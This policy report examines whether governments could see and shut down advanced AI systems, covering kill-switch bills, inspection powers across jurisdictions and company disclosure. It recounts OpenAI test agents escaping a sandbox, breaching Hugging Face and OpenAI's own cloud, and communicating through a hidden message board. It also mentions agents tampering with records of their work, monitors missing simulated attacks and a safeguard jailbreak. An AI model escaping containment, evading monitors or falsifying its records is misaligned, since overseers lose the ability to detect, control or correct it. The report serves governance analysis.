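# Would governments and technology companies let a shutdown authority see what their AI can do?

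## What would an authority need to see before it could shut AI down?

The most capable AI systems are very large computer programs, which a small number of companies build and run in data centres. Some researchers, including some at those companies, have warned that such a system could escape its operators' control and do great harm. A common reply is that people could simply switch it off.

The reply has support in Washington. When a television interviewer asked Donald Trump in April 2026 whether AI needs safeguards or a "kill switch", he answered "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By September he seemed to regard the matter as settled. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Two members of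 Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

People who have studied how to shut AI down describe much more than a single device. The law professor Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a stop is an institutional practice and the red button is only its visible part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours such a switch, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the capability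 has yet to be built (testimony on openparliament.ca).

### The premises of the switch-off argument

The argument assumes that there is a shutdown authority, a person or body, national or international, with the power to order that an AI system be stopped or withdrawn. Given such an authority, the argument holds only if four things are true.

1. The authority sees the danger in time.
2. It has the right to act.
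3. It is willing to act.
4. Its order reaches every running copy of the system.

Without the first, the others are of little use. Laws that let an official halt something normally require grounds, and Perez says any such law must settle what evidence would justify a stop. Willingness depends on evidence too, since few officials will halt a product with millions of users on a hunch. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." To reach the copies that way, though, someone would have to know which cable to unplug.

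*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder of six steps. The first is detection and monitoring. The next four are cutting the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, and forcing network firms to disconnect it. The last is cutting the electricity. Several of these steps can fail if people lack information about the system. It may hold credentials that no human knows about, or copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control.

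One objection is that an authority may not need to see much before it acts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, and holds that response should still work when detection and verification work badly. Gruetzemacher adds that a catastrophe may be easier to notice than a lesser incident. This seems partly right. An authority that knew only that something terrible was happening could shut down whole networks or power grids without finding the cause. But that would do great harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could threaten life support equipment on which enormous numbers of people depend. To shut down less, the authority would have to know more, and an official who can only choose between doing nothing and blacking out a region will probably do nothing for a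 long time. Gruetzemacher also concedes that some incidents could move too fast for people to decide on a response.

Seeing the danger is also not enough. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority or technical capacity was missing. These records include only harm that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often harm went unnoticed, or that visibility is the lesser problem.

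### How developers train, store and run a model

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and so fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights. Inference is running the model, using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both use computing power, or compute. Engineers measure the total work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and often measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Some rules apply only above a given amount of compute, called a compute threshold.

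Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Barnett also argues that even a state that had erased every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other states.

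A company can also use a model internally, often before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. The model may write software, run experiments or undergo tests while nobody outside the company has heard of it.

### Four questions, each harder than the last

An authority has visibility when it knows reliably which AI systems exist, where they run, what they can do and what they are doing. Each of these is harder to know than the one before, partly because the information becomes outdated faster. A list of models might stay accurate for weeks, but a record of what thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing can be wrong within minutes.

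**Does the system exist?** This is easy to answer for a public product, and the switch-off argument's best evidence comes from such a case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable and from a related, restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and finished restoring access on July 1. Officials knew which models to name in the order because Anthropic had announced them.

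The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) described one of the models involved as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. Outsiders might never have heard of this model if it had stayed in the test environment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal systems leave none of the traces that released products leave in user reports, press coverage and outside research, and that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist.

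An authority would need to know everywhere the AI was running. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman worked through an example in 2023 in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI discovers that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. Switching off the ChatGPT website would not be enough, because OpenAI also offered GPT-4 through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It had another API for GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version, and was preparing one for versions that customers had adapted. These might amount to dozens of separate systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services, so it would have to act too. Both firms probably had more copies in experimental projects, perhaps with no systematic catalogue of them.

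Newman was reasoning from outside, and the companies may have kept better lists than he feared. Still, his example is close to a best case, because it involves two friendly companies and a model whose weights were not public. No complete list of copies exists for an open-weight model. A successful shutdown also doesn't always last. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016, sixteen hours after launch, because users had taught it to produce offensive messages. Newman recalls that the company accidentally switched it back on the following week.

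An authority would need to know what a model can do, and no instrument can measure that from the model's weights. Developers and governments rely instead on capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially dangerous ones. A product's name is a poor guide. Perez explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable sat behind filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted. The government justified its June order by pointing to a way around the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Both sides knew that the model existed and who ran it, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was.

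In its July test, OpenAI tried to measure the upper limit of its models' hacking skill. It made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and placed them in what it called a highly isolated environment. OpenAI learned something about their abilities when they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

An authority would need to see what an AI is doing now. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

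Hugging Face had by then stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so a defender can act with very little information. But it could defend only its own servers. On July 19 OpenAI's agents were still at work, taking control of a machine beneath their test environment and then of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A government would also face the problem of tracing an attack to its source. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need.

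Monitoring has improved since, and OpenAI says its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half of the attacks escaped detection every time and only eight were caught every time. Both companies were monitoring systems on their own premises with full access to the logs, while an outside authority would usually have to rely on whatever the companies passed on.

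### Why those in charge delay

OpenAI also had warnings before the July breach. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

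Newman had predicted much the same. The person who can shut a system down, he argues, usually belongs to the organisation that built it, and has money, a career and friendships that depend on its continued operation. A shutdown immediately hurts particular people, such as customers and shareholders, while the benefit, a lower chance of some unknown disaster, is spread over everyone on Earth. If the shutdown works, no disaster happens, and critics will ask whether it was necessary. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and it exploded. If they had waited, they would have had no explosion to show that the delay was necessary.

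Delay also leads to more delay, because decision-makers can always wait for another analysis. Newman's example is the Artemis I rocket, which NASA left on its launch pad as a storm approached because moving it would have meant losing time. By the time the forecast was clear, it was too late to move it. Decisions postponed this way tend to fall to whoever is on duty, who must then make them quickly and under pressure.

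Newman's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal power to do so and used it, but had to take him back within days. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown that had one. The objection has some merit, and it makes visibility more important, because an authority that expects resistance needs evidence it can show to others.

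Newman concludes that an independent group, probably a government body, should hold the power to shut down an AI. He compares this group to the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a failing rocket. He also recommends unambiguous criteria for a shutdown, systems built so that operators can stop them quickly everywhere, and regular rehearsals. He would keep advanced AI out of critical systems and prevent the economy from depending on any single model. Even with these measures, he considers switching AI off "an extremely questionable safety plan".

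A range safety officer watches one rocket on a known path, with instruments fitted for the purpose. An independent AI authority would be free of the developer's motives for delay, but it would lack the direct view of the system that the developer's staff have. The staff who saw the warning on June 27 chose to let the test run. An outside official might have chosen differently, but only if someone had told them about the warning.

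### Who is "we"?

Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked a visiting AI researcher whether, if AI became too dangerous, they could "just unplug it". The researcher answered in a forum essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which describes properties that make any system hard to stop. The system may gain power too fast for people to react, or too quietly for them to notice. It may have no single point of failure, or be able to defend itself or spread. The researcher also asks "who is 'we'", because people may come to depend on the system. Everyone whose livelihood or comfort rests on it has some reason to oppose unplugging it, so people are likely to disagree about whether to switch it off.

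*Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that frontier AI "has no single centre of control". Each company can stop its own systems, and a government may be able to give orders to companies within its reach. Governments also use AI themselves. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that much about this use is difficult to see directly, so it looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in public documents.

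The switch-off argument therefore works in general only if a small group of decision-makers can see which AI systems exist across all companies and governments, where they run, what they can do and what they are doing. That assumption has two parts, and either could fail on its own.

Whether an authority could see all powerful AI depends on whether its holders would reveal it and whether they stay few. Either condition could hold without the other. If there were five developers, each hiding its best model, the authority would have a short list of suspects but would have to get past their defences. If there were five thousand developers willing to disclose their models, it would have to keep track of them all and be sure that there was no one else.

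Optimism about oversight rests mostly on how few companies an authority would have to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because frontier development relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". This is a good argument about training, but it is weaker for a finished model, which needs only a few chips to run. It also does not establish that those companies would be candid. As human-level AI (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person) spreads to more holders, the authority needs honesty from more of them, and a single concealed system may be enough to defeat a shutdown.

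## Who can order a shutdown today, and what may they inspect?

A shutdown authority needs the legal power to inspect an AI system, to judge when it should be stopped, and the legal power to make the company stop it. Legislators have often granted one without the other. No international body holds either power over AI. The table shows the position in four jurisdictions as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Power to stop a system | Right to see inside it |
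|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general power; officials have used export controls to cut off foreign users | No dedicated right; companies give access voluntarily |
| European Union | The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California | None under SB 53, the state's main AI safety law | Developers must send reports, but officials gain no right to inspect |
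| China | Regulators can suspend a service offered to the public | Developers must file information and explain their data and algorithms to inspectors |

### The order against Anthropic

When the US government wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it used an export law because it had no AI shutdown law.

Before Fable launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers joined Anthropic in trying to break the model's safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

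A finding by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, led to the order. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

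*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two very different accounts of what Amazon had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said that someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that Fable had found a few minor ones that were already known.

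Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence. The company later ran the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable had also written one working demonstration of an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write it too. Anthropic had an incentive to play the finding down, but the government published no assessment of its own, and the Cato Institute (2026) points out that there were no reports of an expert-led evaluation behind the decision.

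Officials therefore knew about the model and had helped test it, but they still acted on a tip from another company within about a day. Early access had not given them a measure of danger that both sides would accept.

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences for anything that might reach the military intelligence services of countries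 such as China and Russia.

Neither ground clearly covers a Canadian who types a question to a computer in the United States. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export laws, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

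The order also allowed Anthropic to keep running the models, because it restricted only foreigners' access. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, and lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A company that checked nationality when customers signed up could have obeyed the same order and kept its model online. Inside Anthropic, American staff could keep using the models but their foreign colleagues could not, and Rozenshtein notes that those colleagues might have included some of the people needed to fix the problem.

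Anthropic's older models stayed online, as did the competing models that had matched Fable on Amazon's tasks. Lutnick could in principle have sent similar letters to other American firms, but a letter to Anthropic does not affect a model that a Chinese company trains and runs. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading to other countries.

The order gave officials no right to inspect anything, but it led Anthropic to give them more access. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The company also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and to notify them promptly of serious jailbreaks. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. Four days later he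 lifted the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What American officials see by agreement

Apart from such pressure, federal officials see unreleased models because companies let them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That month, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to require such vetting.

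Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept government access to AI models voluntary. It directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

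The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government's test is the foundation a compulsory system would need, because the test could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Officials finished the framework by August and kept it secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says that no statute lets the government force companies to hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Officials may therefore know more about new models than they did a year ago, while Congress and the public can check less of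 what officials know.

After June, companies also had reason to think that refusing would harm them. On June 26 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, though it might have agreed anyway.

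Even if every company cooperates, the 30-day period begins only when a developer is preparing to release a model, so a company never has to start it for a model it uses only internally.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord signed with Trump on September 29. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives no official a legal right to read the auditors' findings.

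### Where the law requires more

The European Commission has the fullest combination of shutdown and inspection powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross that threshold. They must also assess the model's risks, test it and report serious incidents.

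Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can request access through an API or ask for the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger, even if the developer has not reported it. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

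The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so a request for withdrawal only has to meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate".

These powers cover only models on the European market. A company could obey a Commission order to withdraw its model from Europe and keep running it in its own data centres in Texas. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It is unclear how this fits with the duty to notify the Commission early, particularly when a company never intends to sell the model. The Commission therefore has a much weaker claim to see a research prototype, like the one OpenAI was testing in July, than a product.

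California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside the company but gives officials less power to act on what they learn. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

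Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify.

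SB 53 does not allow California's Office of Emergency Services to enter a data centre, run its own tests or order a shutdown. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the evidence has to come from the developer or an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation. New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then bar states from adding to them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

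China requires developers to file more before the public can use a model. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The registration includes the type of algorithm, its intended use and the provider's own assessment of it. For a chatbot, regulators also ask for the rules workers followed when labelling training data, lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

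The Measures let inspectors require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. However, much of the filing concerns what a chatbot might say, and officials can learn little from a list of blocked keywords about whether the model can hack into a bank. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company's internal model can escape this filing, just as an American company's can escape the 30-day review.

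### What the bills before Congress would change

The first proposal for a federal shutdown power is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. In such an incident, the AI has done at least one of the following:

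- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct

The first three do not require an injury, so the Secretary could act before a disaster. But somebody would have to notice the behaviour and tell the government. Under the bill, this would usually be the company, which would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under this rule, its report would not have been due until August 4.

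The bill would also let the Secretary issue subpoenas and open investigations. These could produce a good deal of evidence if the Secretary already had some reason to look. On-site inspection comes later, as one way to check that a company has carried out a shutdown order.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the trouble over Fable, but the bill's text fits neither very well. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Homeland Security's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left once they were inside another company's servers. The lawyers might win, but they would be arguing the point during an emergency. As for Fable,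 researchers who trick a model into finding software flaws have not caused any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. The technology must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The bill would probably not cover a model that only its developer uses, although the Secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and technology each year.

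Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give officials more evidence, and sooner. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Because the duty covers capabilities, officials could learn of a danger before anything had gone wrong. They would still depend on the developer to recognise the capability and disclose it.

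By December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, none of them yet law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they leave to the companies. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a developer that supplied too little evidence could not launch it.

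The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it addresses the visibility problem most directly, because officials would not have to wait for a report or a release date. But most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants some of the same powers sooner. Its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployment before the next major incident.

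### Vague triggers and abuse of power

Critics worry that officials could use a shutdown power for almost any reason. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have not made clear who would act, what they would shut off, or when this would be justified. All software has flaws, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a system whenever anyone reports a new vulnerability.

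The Kill Switch Act is open to this objection because, under its literal wording, an AI that "pursues" any unintended goal has caused an incident, and AI models do that in small ways all the time. The bill mentions critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings only as examples. It requires an order to be proportionate, which would probably protect a company whose chatbot had only flattered its users. But a court could still have difficulty deciding which incidents were serious enough to justify an order.

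In reply, De Mooy proposes publishing the triggers and keeping the test methods secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on things like encryption key length so that companies can work out their obligations. De Mooy would also limit the length of each review, require written reasons, and grant a right of appeal to another government body.

For AI, a limit on training compute is the easiest to publish. De Mooy warns that developers can structure their work to stay under it, that more efficient algorithms weaken it, and that further training that uses little compute can change a model's abilities without crossing it. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would track the risk more closely but would need far better evidence, and in June the two sides could not agree on what a single jailbreak had shown.

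The fear of abuse also has a recent basis. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to one political party's national committee and refusing it to the other's. Londono (2026), from the other side of American politics, argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.

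Most of these critics do not oppose such a power altogether. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser addresses the worry that industry or politicians would capture a new review agency. Rasser argues that the June shutdown was an example of capture, because one company's unchecked claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown, and that an agency with its own experts and legal safeguards would be harder to use in that way. This seems right about June, though an agency that relied on companies for its evidence would still be partly exposed to capture.

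The Kill Switch Act includes some protection of this kind. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would also have to explain each order to Congress. But the order would stay in force during reconsideration, and if the Secretary failed to answer within five days, the request would count as denied. This process favours speed, as an emergency power probably must, but a wrongly accused company could lose a great deal before a judge heard the case.

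Another objection is that the switch itself would be dangerous. An article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 device that gave the US government access to encrypted calls. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Under the bill, the company would hold the controls and the Secretary would send it an order, so the government would not need a back door. An attacker who took over a company's shutdown controls could still cut off everyone who relied on the model, but companies that run AI services already need a way to turn them off.

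Under De Mooy's proposed time limit, a developer could release its model if the review ran out of time, unless officials invoked some other legal power. This would protect companies from officials who stall, but it would also reward companies that stall by handing over late or incomplete evidence. A fairer rule might start the time limit only once the developer had supplied what the reviewers asked for, though the reviewers would still have to know what to ask for.

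## How much do AI companies disclose now?

Officials can demand evidence only if they know what to ask for, and most of what they know about AI models comes from the companies that build them. These companies publish a lot about the products they sell and show more to a few government testers, but they keep most of their internal research private. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also discovered that some of their own models had done things without the companies' knowledge.

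### What companies tell the public

The broadest measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), gives each of 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much it reveals about one flagship model. The questions cover topics such as where the training data came from, how much compute the training took and how customers use the model. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

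| Company | Model scored | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 |
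| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41, down from 58 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) concludes that companies had become less open. That is probably true, but the drop in the average exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the index team had made several questions harder. The team had also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

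IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions. But IBM does not build the most capable models, and the American companies that build them scored between 14 and 46.

A shutdown authority could not rely on the index even if every company scored 100. The index covers only one announced model from each company, so a company could get full marks while keeping a much stronger model in its laboratory. Many of the questions also have little to do with danger. An official who knew where a model's training data came from would still not know whether the model could break into a power company's network.

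The main public source on dangerous abilities is the system card, a long safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Companies include unflattering results in these reports. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own work. But the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it normally writes a system card only when it launches a product.

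### What companies tell governments

Some governments see more than this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and it received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off. It has also tested a model it calls DERWENT but has not said who made it, so British officials know something about at least one advanced system that the public cannot link to a company.

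Officials in Brussels have had more trouble getting access. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Staffing is also a limit. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the Commission, had 140 staff when Agence Europe reported on it, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

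These arrangements mostly concern models that a company has released or is about to release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released and was not about to be.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when?

The prototype OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, which led the break-in at Hugging Face, was one of several research models the company was training in May and June 2026. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, according to CyberScoop.

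OpenAI gave the agents no internet access in many of these training runs, but let them fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. Agents began leaving files on the server for other agents to read. They also found a way to make the server send requests to the internet for them. The table takes its dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from reporting on the company's technical report.

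| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents moving through the network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
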